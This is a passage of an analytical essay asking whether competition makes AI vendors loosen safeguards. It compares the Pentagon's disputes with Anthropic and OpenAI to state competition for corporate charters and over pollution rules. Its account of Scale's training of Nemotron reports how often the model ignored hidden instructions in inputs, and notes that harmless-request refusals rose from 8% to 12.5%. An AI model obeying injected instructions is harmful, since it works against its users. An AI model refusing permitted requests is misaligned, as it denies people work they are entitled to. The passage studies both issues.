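Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI disputed the impression that a strict vendor had lost a contract to a permissive one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because the models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's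 own safeguards. It also said it had asked the government to offer every AI lab the same terms.

OpenAI has a point about enforcement, because a vendor that runs its own filters can block a request, whereas Anthropic was relying on a contract it couldn't monitor. But the wording of OpenAI's limits was open to interpretation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in early March, OpenAI and the department added a sentence saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Altman said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further change to the contract.

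A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" created an easy loophole. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

The department also tried to weaken the safeguards OpenAI was relying on. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed contract papers that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the wording came from an early draft, and that the department agreed to delete it after OpenAI rejected it. The department says none of its current contracts with OpenAI contains the phrase.

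The papers' status remains unclear. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version in force, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低* (2026). Even by OpenAI's account, a large customer asked in writing for fewer refusals. If that account is right, though, OpenAI turned the request down and kept the customer.

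Outsiders know less about the other two rivals, xAI and Google. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that military users were working with xAI's Grok as well as OpenAI's models by September 2026. Hegseth's order suggests that xAI and Google also had to accept any lawful use. But when Biddle's article appeared, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the two companies' contracts for classified networks, so outsiders could not compare the safeguards that came with them.

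#### Where the dispute stands

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling.

| | District court, Northern California | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
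| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

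The department has nearly finished replacing Claude. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Claude. He also said that, regardless of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake. The department's bargaining power has probably grown, because a buyer with several suppliers can more easily drop one whose terms it dislikes.

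The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect other vendors that want to keep control of their safeguards. The department had complained that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights. Anthropic replied that it had no back door into deployed models, but the majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and held that this could count as manipulating the product, even with good intentions. Every vendor that trains its own models has the same power. The California court noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

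Both rulings leave the department free to buy from someone else. If the department had done only that, Anthropic would have lost a contract over two restrictions, as the two-vendor game predicts. The designation cost it much more. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any replacement vendor would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. A vendor that gave in to that threat would be responding to government pressure rather than to competition.

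The bargaining before the ultimatum is better evidence of competition for customers. A large buyer with alternatives asked for looser terms, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. But the case shows that a vendor may refuse to give up more, even when refusing is very expensive.

Some customers rewarded Anthropic for refusing, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart within days. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it cited a press article suggesting that the lost $200 million might be Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years, according to an excerpt in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The judges still accepted that Anthropic had documented potentially significant losses. A surge in app downloads is weak evidence of whether banks and other businesses will pay for a stricter vendor.

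### Tighter safeguards, and who wanted them

Some vendors have turned away customers to prevent misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, only to selected organisations. In June it launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

Competition may have put little pressure on Anthropic when it restricted Mythos. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Customers who wanted that ability had few other places to get it. The restriction would be stronger evidence against a race to the bottom if Anthropic had kept it after rivals caught up.

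Identity checks can reduce the business a vendor loses by keeping strict defaults. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, security professionals verify their identity to get fuller help. Anthropic's policy similarly allows exemptions from its chemical and biological weapons filters for trusted users. A vendor can then satisfy a bank's security team without loosening the default for unverified users. This gives the bank less reason to look for a more permissive rival, although the vendor has to pay for the checks and will sometimes turn away honest people.

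#### Monitoring that customers disliked

In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a new way to monitor business customers. Anthropic had begun keeping some customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse spread across many sessions and accounts. Companies in regulated industries objected, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, and Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over the same concern.

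Anthropic designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, including financial firms. Activity data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. An automated system looks for signs of misuse and reports them to the customer, whose staff investigate.

The new system keeps some monitoring in place while meeting the demand for privacy. It should work well when a bank wants to catch a rogue employee, but it offers less protection if the customer is responsible for the misuse or would rather not know about it. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, which probably makes misuse spread over many sessions harder to detect.

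This is the best example of ordinary business customers getting a vendor to change its safeguards. They wanted to protect confidential data, and there's no sign that they wanted help with anything harmful, but Anthropic still gave up some of its oversight. TechRadar doesn't report how many customers had threatened to leave, or whether rival vendors were offering them better terms.

#### Safety training for open models

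Companies that download open weights lose the vendor's filters, so some of them may want a model that is already safer without them. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, guidance that lists the main risks for businesses and ways to measure them. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes how Scale, a company that sells training data and AI services, used further training to reduce four of those risks in NVIDIA's open Nemotron models.

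Scale gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency whose computers have no outside connection. The analyst might ask for a summary of public reports on a chemical plant accident, then ask how to cause one. The network has no vendor's filter, so the model itself has to answer the first request and refuse the second. Even a military customer may therefore want a model that refuses some requests.

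| Risk | Measure | Before training | After training | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Risk score, where lower is better | 25.8 | 15.3 | Outsiders |
| Profiling people by guessed traits such as religion | Requests that the model declined | 8% | 59% | Job applicants, tenants and others, plus customers who might face lawsuits |
| Hidden instructions that make the model waste tokens | Instructions that the model ignored | 47% | 93% | The customer, who pays for the tokens |

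The fourth risk was overreliance, where users trust answers they should question. Scale found that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86% of the time when it reasoned before answering, and 37% when it didn't.

The improvement on dangerous requests came with more refusals of harmless ones. An initial round of training on example answers lowered the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later rounds lowered it to 15.3, but by the end the model refused 12.5% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, up from 8%. The training against profiling cost about $186 in computing time, and the model still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks.

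Scale was promoting its own work, and it built its own tests for dangerous requests and profiling. The results also don't show whether the new refusals would persist if a customer fine-tuned the model again. But Scale, NVIDIA and Microsoft evidently expect businesses to want safer models. If the economic models are right, customers will pay more readily for protections that benefit them than for refusals that protect strangers, unless they fear misuse by their own staff or damage to their reputation.

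### What records of customers switching could settle

The Pentagon's bargaining and the objections to Anthropic's retention rule are the best evidence that customers can push vendors to loosen safeguards. Google's filter change may be a third case. None of these cases shows how much business a vendor would have lost by refusing. OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve tuning doesn't show this either, because OpenAI closed the service to its customers.

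The 30-day rule covered only some of Anthropic's models, so the company could use its sales records to compare spending on those models with spending on the rest. If retailers' spending grew by 30% on both groups over the same period, while banks' spending grew by 30% on the models without the rule but only 10% on the models with it, Anthropic probably lost some of the banks' business because of the rule. Anthropic would also need to know where that money went, because the loss would be evidence of competition on safeguards if the banks moved to a vendor with less monitoring, but not if they simply used less AI.

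That comparison would measure the demand for privacy. To measure the demand for looser filters, a vendor would have to change a default while keeping its prices and models the same. Google's 2024 change isn't such a test, because Google released new models, cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro and raised usage limits in the same announcement. In a cleaner test, a vendor could randomly assign new customers a strict or permissive default, let them change it, and record which group spent more over the following year. It would also have to record why customers left and which vendor they chose next, since some might leave the permissive group because they wanted stricter filters.

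## American states competing for company charters

An American company can incorporate in any state, regardless of where it does business. That state's law then governs disputes between the company's managers and its shareholders, and the state collects fees and taxes from the company. More than half of American listed companies have chosen Delaware, a small state where most of them do little business. A company that dislikes its state's law can reincorporate in another state without moving any employees, though its shareholders normally have to approve. Researchers have decades of public records on these moves.

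### When choosing a government works well

*A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) gives the classic reason to welcome this kind of choice. Economists had concluded that no market could reveal what people want from public services, because anyone who admits to wanting a service may have to pay for it. Tiebout answered that people reveal it by choosing where to live. Parents may pick a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and golfers one with a municipal course. If lifeguards' wages rise, beach towns raise taxes, and residents who never swim have to decide whether lower taxes elsewhere are worth the cost of moving.

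The model needs strong assumptions. People can move freely, know how the communities differ and have many to choose from. They live on dividends, so jobs don't limit where they can live. Each community has a best size, set by something fixed such as the length of its beach, and tries to reach it. No community's services help or harm people in another.

Companies meet some of these conditions better than families do, since moving takes little more than legal work and a vote. But managers usually propose the state and shareholders live with the results, whereas Tiebout's family lives with its own choice. The last assumption also rules out harm to outsiders.

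### Cary and Winter

William Cary, a law professor who had run the Securities and Exchange Commission, started the modern debate in 1974. Cary argued that managers decide where a company incorporates, and that they prefer a state whose law makes it hard for shareholders to sue or remove them. A state that wants incorporation fees will therefore offer managers lenient law, because otherwise companies will go to a state that does. Shareholders can do little to stop this, because most own too small a stake to make a fight worthwhile. Cary called the result a race to the bottom and wanted Congress to impose minimum standards on every state.

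Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that if Delaware let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it more expensive to raise money and would struggle against better-governed competitors. Their low share prices would also encourage outsiders to buy them and replace the managers. Winter argued that managers who want to keep their jobs would therefore choose laws that investors like, and states would race to the top to supply them. Bratton (2009) recounts a complaint that later readers reduced Winter's argument to states competing for charters and forgot the pressures from capital markets, product markets and takeovers.

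Both arguments can be right at different points in a company's life. Suppose founders are about to sell shares in a company worth $100 million under a strict law, and a lax law would let managers extract $10 million. Investors who understand this will pay only $90 million under the lax law, so the founders choose the strict one to avoid losing $10 million.

Now suppose the company has been on the stock market for ten years and its chief executive owns 1% of the shares. Moving to the lax state costs shareholders $10 million and is worth $1 million to the chief executive, who bears only $100,000 of the loss. The chief executive will want the company to move, and only a shareholder vote or the threat of a takeover could prevent it. If the chief executive also controls most of the votes through special shares, the vote won't prevent it.

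The dispute is therefore about whether the people harmed by a lax law can account for that harm in the price they pay for shares before someone else chooses the law. New investors can do this when they buy. Existing shareholders can sell, but the share price may already have fallen by then.

### What share prices show

If Winter is right, companies under the winning state's law should be worth more. Daines (2001) tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* using Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by its book value. He compared Delaware companies with others from 1981 to 1996, controlling for size, industry, profitability, investment opportunities and other factors. The Delaware companies were worth about 5% more and were more likely to receive takeover bids.

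Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, point out that this premium varied too much for the quality of Delaware's law to explain it, since the law did not change that dramatically from one year to the next. The premium was 12% in 1986 and 5% in 1987, then 4% in 1991 and 12% in 1992. The two lower figures were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

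The premium also faded. Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, refined the method and found a premium only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. In a working-paper version, Subramanian suggested that Delaware lost its advantage once it became clear that its courts would let a board simply refuse a takeover. Bebchuk and colleagues doubt this, because the courts had largely settled the point several years earlier.

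A more basic problem with the 5% figure is that many companies stayed out of Delaware, which is hard to explain if moving there added 5% to a company's value. Those companies must have differed from the Delaware companies in some way, perhaps in the quality of their managers or in which law firm advised them, and that difference could explain the premium.

Other researchers have measured how share prices changed, relative to the market, when companies announced that they were moving their incorporation to another state, usually Delaware. The best-known study, by Roberta Romano in 1985, found an average gain of 4.18% across 150 moves. Five later studies found averages between −0.15% and 1.04%, and the largest, with 294 moves, found no statistically significant effect. Even the gain in Romano's study may not have come from the change of law, because 63 of the 150 companies were also pursuing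 mergers, which tend to raise share prices by themselves.

The study of 294 moves, by Randall Heron and Wilbur Lewellen, also separated companies by motive. Share prices fell when companies moved to build defences against takeovers but rose when they moved to limit directors' liability. The second result supports Winter's argument. Investors sometimes prefer the more lenient law, possibly because fear of lawsuits makes directors too cautious.

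Even a reliable Delaware premium wouldn't prove that competition helps shareholders. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that competition could push every state towards favouring managers, and Delaware could still have a small premium because of its well-developed legal system. Measuring the effect of competition would mean comparing current state laws with those states would have written without it, which nobody can observe.

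### Laws that protect managers from takeovers

Bebchuk and colleagues therefore ask which laws win companies. Takeovers are a good test because managers' and shareholders' interests clearly diverge. A hostile bidder usually offers shareholders more than the market price and may then replace the managers. Between 1985 and 1991, states passed many laws that made such bids harder. Some endorsed the "poison pill", a defence that typically makes a takeover prohibitively expensive by letting every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply. One study of forty takeover laws found that share prices fell by an average of 0.294% on the day of the first known press report about each law.

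Bebchuk and Cohen counted how many of five standard kinds of takeover law each state had, then looked at where 6,530 listed companies had incorporated by the end of 1999. California had none of these laws and kept 22% of the companies headquartered there. Indiana and Wisconsin had all five and kept about 70%. After allowing for other differences between companies and between states, Bebchuk and Cohen estimated that states with all five laws kept 49% of their local companies and would have kept only 23% without them. States with more of these laws also attracted more companies from elsewhere.

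This is the best evidence for Cary's view. States won companies with laws that shareholders disliked, and the laws weakened the takeover threat on which Winter's argument partly relies. Supporters of competition reply that legislators were protecting powerful local companies, not trying to win charters. That may well be true, but the states don't seem to have lost charters as a result.

The estimates are weakened by the fact that states chose their own takeover laws. Some unmeasured trait, such as close ties between politicians and local business, could explain both the laws and companies' decisions to stay. Researchers also disagree about the most extreme laws, such as those in Pennsylvania and Ohio that let a company recover a hostile bidder's short-term profits. Subramanian found that extreme laws drove companies away, but Bebchuk and Cohen found no clear loss of companies once they examined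 each type of law separately and allowed for more differences between states.

### Whether the other states were competing

*The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (Kahan and Kamar, 2002) argues that both sides had wrongly assumed states were competing for charters. It calculates how much each state would collect annually from one more company with $600 million in assets and no business in the state.

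| State | Extra revenue a year |
|---|---|
| Delaware | $150,000 |
| Georgia | $5,000 |
| Nevada | $85 |
| Texas | $0 |

Nevada, which many commentators considered Delaware's leading rival, collected about $17,000 a year in report fees from its roughly 200 listed companies from out of state, at $85 each. Delaware expected more than $800 million in 2019 from franchise taxes, its annual charge on companies. Kahan and Kamar attribute the other states' lack of effort to the difficulty of catching up with Delaware and to politicians' other priorities.

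They think the lack of competition hurt shareholders. A state that isn't seeking charters writes its company law in response to local politics, which tends to favour managers. Delaware has to keep up with those laws to hold on to its companies, so it protects shareholders less than it would if other states were seriously competing.

Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that the federal government can take over any issue that Delaware handles badly, and has taken over many of the most important ones. If Delaware's law is good for shareholders, the reason may be fear of Congress rather than competition from Nevada.

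In 2001, Nevada took the bold step of exempting directors and officers from much of their liability. Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, saw no convincing evidence that incorporating there lowers a company's share price, and cites a study in which Nevada companies had a higher Tobin's Q than Delaware ones. But the same selection problem applies to Nevada. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) found that investors demand a higher return from companies incorporated outside their home state, including in Delaware, though local favouritism may partly explain this.

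### Texas, Nevada and SB 21

Kahan and Kamar acknowledged that serious competition might develop later, and it has. In early 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, and Tesla moved to Texas that June. According to Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing?*, the Musk cases and other rulings led more companies than ever to consider states where directors are less likely to be personally liable.

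Texas and Nevada amended their company laws in 2025. The Texas changes, adopted in May and June, made lawsuits against directors less likely and wrote into statute the courts' traditional deference to directors' business decisions. Texas had also set up a specialised business court to rival Delaware's, and Nevada had proposed one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nevada Reincorporation Trend Tied to Amended Code* (2025).

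Delaware had already passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in March 2025, amid fears that more companies would leave. The law mainly covers deals between a company and an insider, such as a controlling shareholder, who could sell the company something at an inflated price at the other shareholders' expense. Someone with just over a third of the votes can count as controlling.

Under SB 21, courts can't award damages or block the deal if the right people approved it. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to get approval from an informed committee of directors, from minority shareholders, or from both, provided the approvers have no interest in the deal. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) notes that the law also limits shareholders' demands for company records. Shareholders often need those records to find out whether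 they have a case.

A shareholder in Clearway Energy soon challenged the law. The company had bought assets for $117 million from its controlling shareholder, and the plaintiff argued that SB 21 unlawfully restricted the court's powers and eliminated existing claims, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026) reports that Clearway's lawyers replied that the law did not eliminate such claims and only set the framework for judging them. On 27 February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It also applies to past deals, unless a lawsuit over them was already pending or finished by 17 February 2025.

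Potter Anderson, the firm that defended the law for the state, says officials emphasised keeping Delaware's lead and protecting its franchise revenue. This is a clear example of what Cary described. But politics inside Delaware mattered too. *Should Corporate Law Go Private?*, a 2025 analysis of Delaware's amendments, argues that interest groups shaped SB 21 in ways that seem inconsistent with protecting the state's charter business.

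#### How many companies have left

Published counts of reincorporations differ in what they include. *The State of US Reincorporation in 2025* (Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt, 2025) counts companies that proposed leaving Delaware. Daily Journal's *The Race for Corporate America* gives a Nevada law professor's count of completed moves, and Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) covers proposed moves to Texas. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* includes only companies worth at least $250 million.

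| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolledo and colleagues | Companies proposing to leave Delaware | 18, including 13 for Nevada and 2 for Texas | – |
| Daily Journal | Moves from Delaware to Nevada | 20 to 25 | 13 by about the middle of the year |
| Law360 | Proposals to move from Delaware to Texas | – | 17 by June, with 11 approved so far |
| Analysis Group | Large companies that left Delaware | 21 in 2024 and 2025 combined | 12 in the first half |

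Only 33 large companies left Delaware in two and a half years, and five others moved there. About 3,600 American listed companies are of that size. Delaware changed its law when very few companies had left, so the threat of departures can evidently prompt a legislature to act long before the departures do much damage.

The companies that leave are unusually likely to have one large shareholder. In six of the twelve large departures in early 2026, one shareholder held more than a third of the votes. Michael Dell held 78% at Dell Technologies, which moved to Texas. Cary's argument should apply best to these companies, since the person who wants the lenient law can largely decide the vote. But shareholders have also approved moves at companies without a controlling owner. The investment manager BlackRock was the largest shareholder in FirstCash, with 11%, and in ArcBest, with 15%, and the two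 companies' moves won 54% and 63% of the vote. The vote can still be an obstacle. At Archer Aviation, the proposal to move to Texas failed because only 31% voted for it.

Most companies going public still choose Delaware. Its share of sizeable new listings rose from 77% in 2025 to 87% in the first half of 2026. This fits Winter's argument, because founders who choose bad law get a lower price when investors first value the shares. SpaceX is the large exception, having listed as a Texas company at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Investors evidently still wanted the shares, though they may have applied a discount.

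The share price evidence is again inconclusive. *Cross-firm empirical evidence*, an unsigned analysis from Reincorporation Tracker, found no significant average reaction across 47 recent moves. Investors may think the change of law barely matters, or they may have already marked down companies whose founders could do as they liked.

### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

Nearly all this research is about whether shareholders gain or lose. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, a 2026 law review article, finds virtually no scholarship on whether the choice of state helps companies break the law or deters them from doing so, even though the damage can include mine explosions and aircraft crashes.

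Shareholders can protect themselves by voting, selling their shares or paying less for them, but people who live near a company's mine have none of these options. Suppose a lenient law saves a mining company $10 million on safety, and the resulting accidents cause $50 million in injuries, of which the company expects to pay $5 million. Its shares become more valuable, so the investors who discipline managers in Winter's argument reward them for choosing the lenient state. Scholars have applied the race argument to pollution rules and bank regulators, where losses to outsiders are harder to overlook.

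Selling a tunable model leaves the same gap. The bank can pay less for a model that explains Cobol badly, but unless the bank and the vendor expect to be blamed, neither has reason to lower the price to account for the risk that weakened refusals might help someone defraud a stranger.

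## Pollution and product rules: when competition raised standards

A factory brings wages and taxes, and pollution controls cost its owner money, so a state can hope to win a factory from a neighbour by requiring fewer controls. This competition puts the people who live downwind at risk. Swire, a law professor, recounts that by about 1970 many people thought the states had failed badly at protecting the environment. Fear of a race to the bottom became one of the standard arguments for national rules.

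People who live near a factory can at least vote in the state that regulates it. Some economists think this may be enough to keep states from competing to lower their pollution standards.

### Why competing towns might choose clean air

In 1988, Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, modelled local governments that compete for investment. Workers stay where they are, but capital (machinery and buildings) goes wherever it earns the most. Each town sets a tax t on every unit of capital and a limit a on pollution per worker. Output per worker is f(k, a), where k is capital per worker. Investors can earn r elsewhere, so the town has to leave them r after tax. Workers keep the rest of the output and get the tax revenue back. Each worker's income from local production is therefore

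c = f(k, a) − (r + t)k + tk = f(k, a) − rk.

Firms add capital until the last unit produces just enough to cover its cost, r + t. If the town allows slightly more pollution, income per worker rises at the rate

f_a + t × k_a,

where f_a is the extra output from the pollution itself and k_a is the extra capital that the looser limit attracts. The second term is what tempts a town to undercut its neighbours. It disappears when t is zero, because the new capital then takes out in returns everything it adds to output. A town without the tax allows more pollution only if its residents value the extra output more than the cleaner air, and a national planner would make the same choice. The towns do choose a zero tax, because a positive one drives away capital that would have produced more than the r it costs them.

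Most real towns tax business property to fund services such as schools, which brings the second term back. Suppose another tonne of soot a year would add $300 to residents' incomes, but they would pay $400 to avoid it. A town with no tax refuses the soot. If allowing the soot also attracts $10,000 of machinery taxed at 2%, the town gains another $200 and accepts. The country gains nothing from that $200 if the machinery would have been taxed the same amount elsewhere.

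The result also depends on residents having the same interests. In a town where workers outnumber pensioners, the workers can vote for jobs that bring smoke, which the pensioners breathe too. Yamagishi finds that a later model, in which competition looked efficient, took the strictness of pollution rules as given. Once governments can also use those rules to attract capital, they set them too loose.

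Another assumption, that pollution stays in the town that allowed it, is often false. *Downwind and Out*, a study of American power plants, estimates that 50% to 75% of their emissions leave the state within 12 hours. Some counties that break national air standards receive much of their pollution from coal plants in counties that meet the standards. Voters upwind have little reason to pay for controls that help people in another state.

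Revesz, a law professor at New York University, brought the economists' argument into legal scholarship in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992). The paper asked why, if competition between sellers of ordinary goods benefits the public, competition between states that sell firms the right to locate within their borders should harm it. Revesz also argued that national pollution rules wouldn't end a harmful race, because states could still compete for factories by cutting taxes or neglecting workplace safety. Similarly, a minimum standard for filters alone could lead AI vendors to compete by cutting back on monitoring.

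Kirsten Engel, Daniel Esty, Joshua Sarnoff and Peter Swire published replies in the mid-1990s. Swire thought national politics might protect the environment better than state politics. A governor notices a company that threatens to leave, but may not notice thousands of people who each breathe slightly worse air. The critics have a good point that the model produces an efficient result only under conditions that few places meet. That doesn't establish that states actually race, or that the race does much damage.

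### Do states relax, and do factories move?

In a race to the bottom, the data should show states responding only to neighbors that inspect less than they do. If Ohio inspects factories more than Indiana does, it should cut back for fear of losing them, but if it already inspects less, it has no reason to respond.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to enforcement in the states they compete with for investment, but not in the lopsided way the theory predicts. This suggests that a stricter rival can lead a state to enforce more strictly, just as a laxer one can lead it to enforce less strictly. Since all the states were enforcing federal laws, the study can't show what they would have done without a national floor.

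Konisky's result doesn't hold everywhere. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the lopsided pattern in surface mining, where states adjusted when they were stricter than their competitors but not when they were laxer. Mining may be unusual because coal from one state competes directly with coal from other states. A state survey described in *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* found that regulators were sensitive to how their decisions affect industry, which is at least consistent with a race.

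A federal minimum standard can also become a maximum. Many states have passed laws that stop their own environmental agencies from setting stricter limits than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, traced how these laws spread and found that economic competition between states drove them. A state with such a law must still meet the federal minimum, but its regulators can't set stricter limits to deal with a local problem.

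States might race to loosen their rules if officials feared that factories would leave, even if none ever did. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed research on actual moves in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They concluded that stricter rules can reduce trade, jobs and investment in the short run, mainly in a few industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce, such as transport costs and access to customers.

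| Study | What it compared | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Greenstone, 2002 | American counties under stricter and looser air rules, 1972–1987 | About 590,000 fewer jobs in polluting industries in the stricter counties, relative to the others |
| Levinson and Taylor, 2008 | American industries' pollution control costs and trade with Canada and Mexico, 1977–1986 | For the average industry, about 10% of the growth in trade |
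| Hanna, 2010 | American multinationals under stricter and looser air rules | Foreign assets up 5.3% and foreign output up 9% |

Greenstone's figure was only about 3% of American manufacturing employment at the time. It is also a difference between two groups of counties, so it counts a job twice if it moved from a strict county to a lax one, once as a loss and once as a gain. The country as a whole lost fewer jobs than the figure.

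These findings are only mildly reassuring about AI. A chemical company that leaves a strict state has to abandon a plant and build another, while a bank that wants looser filters has to test a new model and perhaps repeat its tuning, which is much cheaper. Customers of AI vendors could therefore respond far more to lax rules than manufacturers have.

### How California's car rules spread

Competition can also raise standards, as it did for cars. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how strict rules in one large market can lead to stricter rules elsewhere, which he called the California effect.

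California began a statewide effort against vehicle pollution in 1957, about a decade before the federal government. In 1967 Congress barred the other states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars, because differing state rules would have made production very difficult for manufacturers. It let California apply to what is now the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), Judge Howell quotes a California senator who told Congress that the state would act as "a testing agent" for the country.

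Federal regulators borrowed most of the first national emissions standards from California. In 1988 California required new cars to carry equipment that diagnoses faults in their emissions controls, and Congress required it nationally two years later. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards instead of the federal ones. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California's regulator estimated that states following its rules accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

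Vogel found a similar pattern in Europe in the 1980s. German makers of large cars already fitted catalytic converters for the American market, so stricter European rules would add less to their costs than to those of French and Italian makers of small cars. West Germany pushed for the stricter rules. Companies that have already paid to meet a high standard may want it to apply to their rivals.

### When one market's rules reach everyone else

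In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), law professor Anu Bradford gave five conditions for a market's rules to spread abroad without a treaty, drawing mainly on the European Union.

Strict product rules can raise standards this way only if the market is too big for companies to give up. A carmaker that disliked California's rules could stop selling there, but it would lose customers in the most populous American state. If a small state had the same rules, carmakers might offer fewer car models there.

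Its regulators also need the skill and legal power to enforce the rules, since otherwise foreign companies have little reason to change. In 2001 the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, even though both companies were American and US authorities had been willing to allow the deal.

A large market and the capacity to regulate raise standards only if the government wants strict rules. The European Union's 2006 chemicals law (REACH) required companies to register chemicals and supply safety data before selling them in quantity. American law at the time put more of the burden on regulators to show that a chemical was dangerous. A company selling in both markets had to collect the data for Europe anyway.

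The fourth condition is that buyers can't move away. European shoppers buy their food in Europe, so a foreign food company can't avoid European food rules by moving its headquarters. Financial rules are easier to avoid, since a fund facing a tax on its trades may be able to trade elsewhere, and state company law is easier still.

Finally, making the product in several versions has to be costly. Farmers who grow genetically modified crops for export have trouble separating varieties that Europe has approved from those it hasn't, because pollen blows between fields and grain shares trucks and silos. Some find it easier to grow only what Europe accepts. By contrast, a clothing company can obey French wage law in France and pay far less for the same work in Vietnam.

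Cars met this fifth condition only partly. For years manufacturers sold many models in two versions, one for California and one for the other states. California's rules still spread, because other states and Congress adopted them. The law never required more than two versions of a model, since any state that didn't follow the federal standards had to copy California's exactly.

Exporters can adopt their customers' standards even when no product rule requires it. In *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski studied the spread of ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, across 108 countries over seven years. Companies that adopt it set environmental goals and procedures for meeting them, and outside auditors can certify that they have done so. Companies were more likely to adopt ISO 14001 if their country's main export markets had adopted it. Trade therefore encouraged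 higher standards only in countries whose customers had high standards.

ISO 14001 doesn't limit pollution, so a certified factory can still pollute heavily. The study is better evidence that buyers influence how suppliers manage themselves than that buyers get them to pollute less.

### How Congress cut off the upward pull

California's influence always depended on federal permission. The EPA granted the state more than 100 waivers over half a century, under presidents of both parties, and refused one in full only once. But in February 2025 the agency relabelled three existing waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a new federal rule by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most laws need.

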